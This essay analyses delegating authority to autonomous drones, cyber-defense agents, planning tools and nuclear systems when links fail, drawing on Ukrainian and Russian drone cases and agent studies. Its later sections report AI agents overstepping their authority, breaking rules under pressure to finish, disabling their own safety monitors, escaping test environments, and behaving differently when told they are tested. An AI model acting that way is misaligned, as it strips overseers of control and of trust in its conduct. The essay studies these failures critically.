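The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select targets itself.

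The line is harder to apply when an operator chooses a group of targets rather than a single one. For example, an operator might send drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. A Just Security article raises the question of whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby that might have belonged to the formation. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could also identify and prioritize targets with onboard vision, so both could contribute to the decision.

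Even if an operator has locked a drone onto a target, he can't change his mind once jamming cuts the link. Ukrainian engineers have extended the distance at which drones recognize targets from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, according to CSIS. This lets a drone lock on before it comes within a jammer's range. At 100 kilometers per hour, it also lengthens the final run from 11 seconds to 36. If an ambulance pulls up beside the target during that time, the operator may be unable to call the drone off.

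Equipment that locks a drone onto a target can often search for targets too. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, recognizes infantry, artillery and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans. Its maker says that it locks on from 1 kilometer away and that operators can load a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. An army that owns such a kit may only need to change the instructions to let its drones choose targets.

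Targeting software can also influence the choice while the link works, by highlighting objects on the pilot's screen and advising which to attack first. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, argues in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. A pilot who deferred would keep formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, but the software would gain much of the real authority.

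### How much does terminal guidance help?

Operators told CSIS that attacks by cheap FPV drones succeed only about 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%. Autonomous navigation reportedly raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The benefit of guidance may be smaller than it looks. The figures come from interviews, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. A "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target instead of at its weakest point. For a skilled pilot, going from 40% to 75% would less than double the success rate.

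They also don't show how many drones are lost to jamming. Skilled pilots do about three times as well as average, which suggests that jamming isn't the main cause of many failures, unless those pilots fly where there is less of it. CSIS lists terrain, moving targets and the difficulty of flying among other causes. Signals can also arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck going 60 kilometers per hour travels 33 to 50 meters in that time. Terminal guidance therefore helps when the signal is delayed as well as when it is lost.

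In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The article called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems much too high. If half of a fixed number of drones became three or four times as likely to hit, there would be only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits in total.

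Bondar was estimating a goal, not counting deliveries, but later reports agree that the technology spread. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, says that short-range FPV drones began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and that fixed-wing "middle strike" drones followed in 2026. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says that terminal guidance has made drones that strike more than 100 kilometers away harder to stop. A jammer has an even greater advantage over a pilot at that distance.

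As of August 2026, both countries used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation. Volokhov likewise said the operator must first find and identify the target.

Some units may have gone further. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartia brigade described using Bumblebee drones, which work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, and can pick out a particular target from a database, lock onto it and strike. This could mean that the drone selects its own target, or that it recognizes one a soldier selected before launch.

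### The test near Bakhmut

Around 2024, a Ukrainian team sent ten AI-controlled quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut. The test became widely known in June 2026, after Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to *New Scientist*. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, according to UNITED24 Media. The team couldn't see any video from the drones.

People chose the area and launched the drones, which then selected what to attack there. But Kokhanovskyy also said, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is literally true, the software found targets but did little to choose among them. The people who chose the area had made most of the decision, much as artillery officers do when they shell a field. They still gave up the chance to spare a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

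The evidence for the deaths is weak. Nobody watched the attack. Kokhanovskyy says operators later flew other drones into the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. Other weapons could have caused some of that damage, and Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, has a commercial interest in showing that his products work. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as an arms producer's claim, and UNITED24 Media says his statements are still the only evidence. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) nevertheless treats the deaths of at least two combatants as established.

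Even if the drones did kill soldiers, they may not have been the first to do so without a human choosing the target. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2s were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

It isn't clear whether jamming was the reason for the Bakhmut test. The drones had no communications link from the start, so there was none for an enemy to jam during the flight. The designers may have expected jamming or wanted to learn whether ten drones could attack without ten pilots. Ukraine does not seem to have made such attacks routine, since its defense ministry still requires a person to verify targets.

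### Russian drones without radios

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. They were Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

Operators directed the drone toward the gas station, according to Ukrainian officials and experts cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). In the final part of the flight, the drone's software selected a target. It had reportedly been trained to recognize propane tanks. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded.

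People therefore decided to attack a gas station in a city and chose what kind of object the drone should look for there. The drone selected which object to fly at and how to reach it. It doesn't seem to have targeted the three people who died. A drone with terminal guidance could have hit the same building after a pilot locked it onto a tank. But a pilot with a working video link might have seen the building or the people in time and turned away.

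Ruberry (2026) describes the drone as fully autonomous in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. People picked the gas station and the drone picked a propane tank, so the description fits better if the target was the tank than if it was the station.

Investigators had good reasons to think that no pilot was flying the Molniya drone that struck. According to Meduza, the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included this one transmitted no radio signals. The drones carried Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The data on this drone's minicomputer was not encrypted, so experts could read its stored terrain images and its code for recognizing targets.

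Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who want the world to condemn Russian attacks. The *New York Times* did not publish photographs of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but its reporters photographed minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

According to The Insider, Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. A few months earlier, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* mentioned "resulting civilian casualties" from another drone, the V2U. Both statements could be right if the earlier casualties were injuries or undocumented deaths.

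The V2U, a drone Russia has used since at least February 2025, is the best evidence that jamming has moved the choice of target from people to machines. Ukrainian analysts found that it had enough computing power to recognize targets but no equipment for an operator to control it. The CSIS study of Russia concludes that the V2U is likely fully autonomous, and that Russia began building drones like it under pressure from electronic warfare, blocked satellite navigation and heavy losses.

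The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no radio, so there was no link for jamming to cut. If its designers feared only jamming, they could have included a radio and let the software take over when the signal failed. The VGI-9 works roughly this way, since the pilot can still correct the drone's path if the link survives. A drone without a radio has standing authority from launch, and nobody can recall it even if there is no jamming.

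There are reasons besides jamming to leave out a radio. A drone without one is cheaper and lighter, and it gives off no signal for defenders to detect. Russia also doesn't need a pilot for each drone if it launches them in waves, as it did at Zaporizhzhia. Jamming probably contributed to the decision, since the designers may have expected so much of it that a radio seemed useless, but we can't tell from the wreckage how much it contributed.

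### Keeping the pilot in control with a cable

Armies can also protect the link. A fiber-optic drone unrolls a thin glass thread as it flies, and the thread carries its video and the pilot's commands as light. Radio jammers can't affect this link, which also keeps working when the drone drops behind a hill.

Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic drones make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its shift shows that a military under heavy jamming can respond by strengthening the link on a large scale. In the delegation model, the Guard has lowered *d*, the chance that the link is down when the pilot needs it.

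The fiber-optic cable adds weight. Standard coated fiber weighs about 70 grams per kilometer, so 20 kilometers weigh about 1.4 kilograms, not counting the spool. That is nearly half the load of a drone that can lift 3 kilograms, which leaves less capacity for explosives. The cable can also snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can fly.

For a target 100 kilometers away, the fiber alone would weigh 7 kilograms. This may help explain why Ukraine's longer-range drones use terminal guidance instead. The pilot can keep control where a cable is practical, but over longer distances the choice is more often between a radio link that can be jammed and a drone that can finish the attack without the pilot.

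Manufacturers have also improved the radios. Skydio, an American drone company, told CSIS that its older X2 drone performed poorly against Russian jamming because it used fixed frequencies. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine, its teams developed the X10D, which can resist jamming. Such radios let the pilot stay in control for longer, though a strong enough jammer can still block them at close range.

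### Too few pilots

A reliable link would not remove the other reasons for autonomy. The Ukrainian military's main technological aim is to take its soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more soldiers. Autonomous features also let more people operate drones. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use drones with these features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to fly an ordinary FPV drone takes much longer.

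Ukraine also puts AI guidance in interceptors, the drones that chase and destroy other drones. The Strategist says that faster interceptors with this guidance are meant to counter Russian jet-powered drones. The problem in that case is mainly the target's speed rather than jamming. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports success rates as high as 95% for interceptors with AI assistance, but gives no comparable figure for interceptors without it.

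Swarms are the clearest case in which a better link would not be enough, because one pilot cannot steer ten drones into ten targets at once. Fiber-optic cable can't solve the shortage of pilots, since each drone still needs its own. Ukraine's swarms were still small experiments in early 2025, but Russia's V2U drones reportedly coordinate by recognizing visual markings on one another, which also avoids the need for radio.

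## Could AI agents that plan and act be given standing authority?

An attack drone's software may pick the target, but the drone can do only one thing to it. An AI agent also chooses what to do. For example, an agent that defends a computer network might see an officer's account log in from an unfamiliar machine. It could lock the account, disconnect the server, delete a suspicious file, plant a fake password file to see who opens it, or ask a person. It would then look at the result and choose its next action.

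Authority is much harder to write down for an agent that plans and acts than for a drone. An army can limit a drone with a map, a time limit and a list of target types. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, too many for anyone to review in advance. Its superiors can restrict which tools it uses and which machines it touches. Beyond that, they have to state an aim and trust the agent's choices, as officers trust their subordinates' choices under mission command.

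Software could act without contact with its makers before today's AI agents existed. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, spread to computers with no internet connection, where its makers couldn't direct it. But they had already chosen which industrial controllers it would attack and what it would do to them. An AI agent given the same task would make some of those choices itself.

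### Network defense

In network defense the link to a human usually works but may be too slow, so Feaver and Geers think a machine may have to hold the authority to respond. Leaders also can't describe the next attack in advance the way Eisenhower could describe a bomber raid, because there is so much malicious code. Antivirus companies were already collecting more than 100,000 samples a day when Feaver and Geers wrote. They conclude that permission for cyber defense may have to be looser than nuclear permission was.

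They also give a reason to doubt the hurry. Hackers usually need many steps, taken at human speed, to get from the first break-in to the damage, and defenders can catch them at any of these. That was a fair point in 2017, but it is weaker if AI agents take the steps. In April 2026 the US Army invited executives from 14 technology firms to a wargame set in 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The enemy's AI launched wave after wave of attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses faster than people could keep up. (This was the game's premise, so it isn't evidence about how fast real attacks are.)

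Defense is the easier case because it doesn't require knowing who attacked. The Pentagon never established precisely who put malicious code on its networks in 2008, but it could still ban flash drives, which had carried the code in. Feaver and Geers would require firm identification of the attacker before any significant retaliation.

Losing the link is a separate reason for autonomy. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent, designed for a NATO research group, that would run on the computers of a single vehicle, ship or drone. It assumes that enemy code has already got in and that the vehicle can rarely communicate, because the enemy is jamming it or its own side is keeping radio silence. Defenders normally send data to a central office, where specialists look for intruders. They can't do this without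 a link, and the vehicle's crew probably lacks the skill or time to do the job.

The agent could delete or quarantine software without asking, but only under rules of engagement and on the computer where it resides. It could copy itself to another friendly computer only under exceptional, specified conditions. A person could redirect it whenever contact allowed, so the agent would have standing authority subject to a veto that people will often be unable to use. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent might break the computer it is defending, and would weigh that risk against the deaths an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

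The agent would also have a reason to keep quiet when the link works, because enemy code may be searching for it and its messages could reveal it. So a supervisor who hears nothing can't tell whether the link is down, the agent is hiding, or the enemy has destroyed it.

No agent with these abilities existed when the NATO group wrote, although *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018) mentions an early one on a quadcopter. The agents the US Army uses in 2026 work under much easier conditions, on its own network and with people watching. By August, Army Cyber Command had 17 groups of agents searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said humans were still responsible for all risk and no agent had permission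 to take risks by itself.

He expects the restrictions to change. In October, he asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). He said none of the agents had strayed so far.

The plans for a pilot called Project Griffin go further. The Army wants agents that block intruders automatically, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. Administrators would set how confident the system must be before it acts. They could stop pending actions with a "master kill switch" and reverse the agents' commands with an "undo" function. In late October the Army named the two vendors it picked for the pilot, which is worth $2.6 million in total, Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

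The undo function may matter more than the kill switch, because the switch helps only if a person notices a mistake before the action finishes. In the model of delegation, a subordinate whose link is always too slow had to keep the error rate *e* below about 0.008. If undoing mistakes cuts the harm from each one from 100 to 5, the limit rises to about 0.16. An agent that wrongly locks an account can unlock it a minute later, but if it disconnects a system that troops are using to call for help, reconnecting it may come too late.

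Full autonomy is still a forecast. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. After the April wargame, Eubank's staff began working on a "risk continuum" that could give agents more freedom in war than in peace. This authority would be conditional on a war or a flood of attacks, not on losing contact with headquarters.

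The Army is also interested in offense. Feaver and Geers thought an aggressive counterattack might not need advance authority, because the technical work would take so much human planning anyway. AI agents have made that assumption doubtful. By August 2026, several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. In October, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents about an early Army program, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that find their way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently.

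Feaver and Geers were therefore right that defense would come first, but the Army began planning for offense soon afterward. An agent that can attack by itself might still need a person's approval first. Approval would be harder to get inside an enemy's network, where messages to and from headquarters could reveal the intrusion.

### Command staffs

A large language model normally runs in a distant data center. If jamming cuts a brigade off from that data center, the brigade loses its agent, so the agent cannot act alone. An army that wants agents near the front has to move the computing there first.

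American forces are trying to do this. The Army's Project ARIA includes a "model armory" to bring AI to frontline units, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The Marines want tools that keep running when they lose their connection to the cloud, as Tucker (2026) reports in *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*. A report published by The Republic of Agora (2025) recommends both computers that can host AI agents during contested operations and redundant communications.

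AI adoption is slower near the front than in large headquarters. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) reports that AI tools have reached the Pentagon's general staffs but remain hard to introduce at scale in smaller units. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* points out that a local model is only as good as the data it can take in, and jamming cuts off data as well as orders, so the model needs local information.

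The planning tools that the Army has tested leave the decision with people. During a large exercise in California in July 2026, the Army tried COA-GPT, which generates possible plans and helps officers compare them. The developers hope to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). They present the tool as a way to equip soldiers, not replace them.

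Agents may still gain influence that nobody formally gave them. In July 2025 a team at the US Army War College asked an AI system for a plan during a Pacific wargame. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and that the players took thirty minutes to notice. One of them still defended it: "The machine said it was okay." This is one anecdote, from researchers who oppose handing staff decisions to agents, and newer models may plan better. It still illustrates what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because the system influenced the team even though the team could have rejected its plan at any time.

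Errors can also pass from one agent to another. An experiment described in Small Wars Journal arranged several agents like a military staff, with one combining the others' work as an executive officer would. A later agent turned the results into a briefing without direct access to the original scenario. If an earlier agent had left out a river, the briefing agent could not have caught the omission by checking the scenario. A commander cut off from the units near the river might not catch it either.

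In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) makes the clearest proposal for trusting agents when contact fails. He wants the military to put agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions, run them on models that the units control, and build trust by watching how they perform when cut off. The commander would own all the risk. Wilcox and Metcalf reject the comparison with mission command because they think mission command depends on a commander's judgment and bond with the troops, which software can't reproduce. None of the Army planning tools described here lets an agent issue orders when units lose contact with headquarters, so for now the dispute is about what armies should build.

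### Nuclear retaliation

In a 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed giving an AI system part of the decision to retaliate. They feared that hypersonic and stealthy missiles would leave a president too little time to recognize an attack, choose a response and send the order. Their system would detect the attack, decide, and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen beforehand.

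The president would still choose the response, as a British prime minister does in a letter to a submarine captain. The machine would determine whether the attack was real, as Stanislav Petrov had to do in 1983. It would presumably also have to act on a warning, because waiting for explosions would sacrifice the speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted. Perimeter, the Soviet system known as the Dead Hand, required both nuclear explosions and a human crew. The American version could therefore lack both of these main safeguards.

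How much the proposal would help depends on which forces the president is trying to save. Missiles in silos have to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours later, if an order reaches them or their captains already have one. A government that worries mainly about losing its leaders can use relay aircraft, successors or sealed letters, none of which requires a machine that decides within minutes.

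The proposal met strong resistance. Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine a month later that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, strongly favored military AI but said nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Lowther and McGiffin repeated their proposal in 2024.

No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so designers would have to train an AI system on simulations, which may leave out whatever goes wrong in practice. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the American warning computers and looked like a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the radars and satellites and found nothing. A machine could make the same check, but it would need a rule for sensors that disagree, and a rule that made it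 wait would use up some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

By 2025, discussion had moved toward less dramatic uses of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* is the scenario handout for a workshop that brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and others to Washington that April. It covers the use of AI in early warning, in changing target lists during a war, and in helping leaders make decisions. It describes four imagined worlds that differ in how much AI is used in nuclear command and how strong international rules are.

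None of these worlds explicitly gives a machine the final decision to launch. In "AI Arms Race", human oversight is still "nominally in place", but leaders struggle to keep up with AI that detects threats and selects targets. Even the world with the best rules includes doubts about whether human control would survive a very short crisis. These futures are invented, so they can't show how likely any of this is, but they suggest that the organizers worried less about a president handing the launch decision to a machine than about leaders having no time to question its advice.

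### When the slow link is the user

Most people who use AI agents face no jamming. Their own attention is the bottleneck, because the agent has to wait while they read and approve each request.

The best measurements I know of come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and by default asks permission before many of its actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Anthropic reported in a later post about a new approval feature that users accepted 93% of the permission requests they received.

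Suppose an agent makes 60 requests during a task and each one takes its user a minute, including the time to get back to other work. Answering them all takes an hour, and at a 93% acceptance rate the user refuses about four. The hour is well spent if one of those four would have deleted a customer database, but not if all four would only have produced badly named files. A user who clicks "yes" without reading still loses much of the hour and gets little protection, so turning the requests off may remove less protection than it seems to.

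Users who turn off approval requests don't necessarily stop supervising. Experienced users in the same study interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from its user.) Many seem to have moved from approving each act to something like command by negation, in which the agent proceeds unless they object. But experience may not have caused the difference, because people who dislike handing over control may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session.

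A few people let agents work when nobody can veto their actions. Nichols says that dozens of agents on computers in his basement have hunted for underpriced AI hardware around the clock, even when he is "unreachable". He calls it a hobby. Nobody has cut his communication with the agents, and he could presumably have them wait until morning.

Convenience therefore pushes authority down too, but differently from fear. Claude Code's users are more like the companies Bloom and colleagues studied, where plant managers had more freedom when asking headquarters was harder. Eisenhower was preparing for an event he hoped would never happen, and he couldn't test whether his commanders would handle it well. A Claude Code user sees the results every day and can hand over a little more authority each time nothing goes wrong. Eubank's plan to relax restrictions as the Army's agents prove themselves looks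 much the same, although he justifies it by the speed of enemy attacks.

Users can also reduce the interruptions without giving up as much control. Anthropic found that restricting Claude Code to part of the computer and network cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. The agent can act freely within those limits, where a mistake does little harm, but must ask before going outside them.

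Authority given for convenience also lasts longer than authority given in case communication fails. An agent on automatic approval keeps its authority even while the user is sitting at the keyboard, whereas Eisenhower's commanders lost theirs as soon as they could reach the president. In the model's starting example, standing authority of this kind raised the expected harm tenfold.

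## Is an AI agent like an officer trusted with advance authority?

Eisenhower could accept predelegation partly because he trusted the officers who held it. Feaver and Geers think the risk was tolerable only if commanders acted "with complete integrity". Eisenhower's trust depended on conditions that are hard to reproduce for an AI agent, though some have substitutes.

### What the president relied on

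At most seven commanders held the authority, so the president could know each of them personally. An army that trusts one AI agent can run a thousand copies of it the same day. It could choose to run only seven, but agents are attractive largely because they are cheap to copy.

Each commander had also served for decades before he received the authority, and his superiors had seen how he behaved when he was tired, frightened or wrong. An agent's record is much shorter, because developers often replace a model within months and the new version may behave differently.

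Burr reports that Eisenhower wanted the commanders briefed in person so that they would be of "one mind" about the instructions. A commander at such a briefing could ask what counted as a major attack. An AI agent is briefed in text, which has the advantage that every copy of the agent receives the same words, but an agent that can repeat a rule correctly may still break it.

No briefing covers everything, so the president also needed officers who could guess what he would have wanted. Most of them had fought in the same war he had. Language models can often make a good guess too, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including works on strategy. But they usually know much less about the particular people they serve.

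An officer who used a nuclear weapon on a false alarm could expect a court-martial. This threat mattered most when there was no real attack, because after a real one there might be no court left. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose. Developers can retrain it after a mistake, which corrects every copy at once but doesn't prevent the first mistake. They can penalize that mistake beforehand in simulation, but only if someone thought to simulate it.

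Finally, Eisenhower's instructions permitted commanders to use the weapons but didn't order them to. The instructions said that the armed forces "are authorized" to use them, so a commander who doubted the evidence could wait without disobeying. By contrast, developers often train or instruct AI agents to keep working until the task is done.

### The case for the machine

Officers have weaknesses that a machine doesn't share. B-59's officers had to judge whether a war had begun while men around them were fainting from the heat. General LeMay wanted to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off. An AI agent doesn't get tired, and it has no personal glory to gain from fighting. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on national security uses, similarly argues that models can take in more data than people, process it faster and generate ideas "without human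 bias or emotion".

An AI agent's biggest advantage over an officer may be that it can be tested many times. Nobody could repeatedly cut LeMay off from Washington to see what he would do. In the model of delegation, if a wrongful act did ten times as much harm as a rightful one prevented, the subordinate had to err less than once in 250 peacetime losses of contact. An agent that erred exactly that often would get through 750 trials without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.996⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 750 trials without a mistake, which a computer might run overnight, would be good evidence that an agent is reliable enough.

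Only integrity keeps a general within the terms of his predelegated authority, but software can also limit what an agent is able to do. An agent without the password to a computer usually can't change anything on it, whatever it concludes about the emergency.

### Do agents keep to their instructions?

Written limits can keep an AI agent within its authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder that held some junk files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1% of runs when otherwise identical tasks omitted that passage.

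The software around the model also affected how often agents exceeded their authority. In three products that let agents proceed fairly freely, they did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. In a fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, the rate was 0.2% to 4.5%. This supports the case for fixing an agent's scope in software, although stopping to ask works only if somebody can answer.

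Sometimes a subordinate can't complete a task without breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) contains 97 office tasks of this kind. In one, the company's finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and one is missing. The agent can either stop and report the problem or break the rule and finish.

The researchers ran 12 open models with and without pressure to finish. To apply pressure, they instructed the agent to finish the task and had the software send it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

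| Where the agent found the rule | Broke it without pressure | Broke it under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Telling the agent the rules directly therefore helps a lot, much as a personal briefing helped Eisenhower's commanders. But a leader can't repeat every rule that might matter in an emergency, and agents were much worse at following rules they had to find themselves.

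When agents broke document rules under pressure, they had usually found the rule first. In 98.3% of these violations, the rule had appeared in the agent's material before the agent began using the work tools. Another AI model reviewed a sample of the violations and found that in 89% of them, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

Many tasks offered an emergency procedure that agents could use only under certain conditions, such as an open incident. This is very close to conditional authority. The agents most often broke rules by using such a procedure when its conditions weren't met, treating a blocked task as if it were the emergency.

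Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so this weakness isn't inherent in language models. The study included no closed models. By design, every task could be completed only by breaking a rule, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary office work. They are more relevant to a subordinate who is cut off, because nobody can change the task or waive the rule.

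Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, also tested whether the user's attitude matters. Three open models broke the rule in 68.8% of runs when nobody was there, and in 65.3% when a scripted user said he trusted the agent and told it to carry on. The rate fell to 41.7% when the user kept asking the agent to justify what it had just done. Trust had no clear effect on these agents, though it might make an officer more careful. A commercial model, tested separately, broke rules in 27.1% of runs under pressure and in none without it.

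An agent cut off by jamming might also have to work for a long time with unreliable tools. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that both conditions made agents worse at keeping to constraints when planning trips, and that the agents neglected users' explicit requirements more than common-sense ones.

OpenAI has seen related problems in its own use of AI. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had not caught, and reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)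 reports that the company had not determined whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

Most officers would stop if they learned that an exercise had become real. Anthropic reviewed incidents from security exercises and edited one record to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model still took harmful actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real damage. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

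### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have been putting language models in charge of imaginary countries for several years. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are now far out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The players led two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents could make a player's action more escalatory than intended.

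Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This may be too high, because he counted every action at or above a certain level, and threats of a larger strike rank above that level. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding something, even when losing.

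GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear posturing in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. When it had a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in every game and won six of eight against its rivals. Whether or not a model can feel fear, time pressure changed its choices much as fear might change a person's. This matters for delegation because leaders are most likely to give authority away when time is short.

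The experiment has serious limits. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory, so the rules rewarded escalation. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. The experiment included only 21 games and had no human players for comparison.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without the game or its rewards. It used multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and asked each version of a question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

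Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Someone who had seen only its answers to Jensen's questions would probably not have expected its behavior in Payne's deadline games, because even hundreds of thousands of trials can leave out a condition that changes a model's behavior.

A model may also answer differently when told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, each in the role of a national leader, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the overall average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's own average fell.

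Chupilkin points out that this doesn't prove deception, and he can't tell which words caused the effect. It still weakens the argument from testing, because 750 clean trials are reassuring only if the agent would behave the same way outside a test. Officers also behave better during inspections, but their superiors have seen how they act between inspections, over decades.

### Ten officers or ten copies

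Copies of one AI system can all make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose ten officers lose contact and each independently has a 4% chance of making a mistake. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. The chance that all ten do is 0.04¹⁰, about 1 in 100 trillion.

If the officers were replaced with ten copies of one system that receive the same input and always respond in the same way, the average number of errors would still be 0.4, but there would be a 4% chance that all ten err and a 96% chance that none does.

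If one wrongful act does all the harm, ten identical copies are safer than ten officers, because the chance that at least one errs is 4% rather than 33.5%. But the copies can't check one another. If two officers must agree before anyone acts, both err only 0.16% of the time, whereas two copies both err 4% of the time. The copies have the same weakness when the error is a failure to respond, since at least one of ten officers will almost certainly notice a real attack, but all ten copies may miss it.

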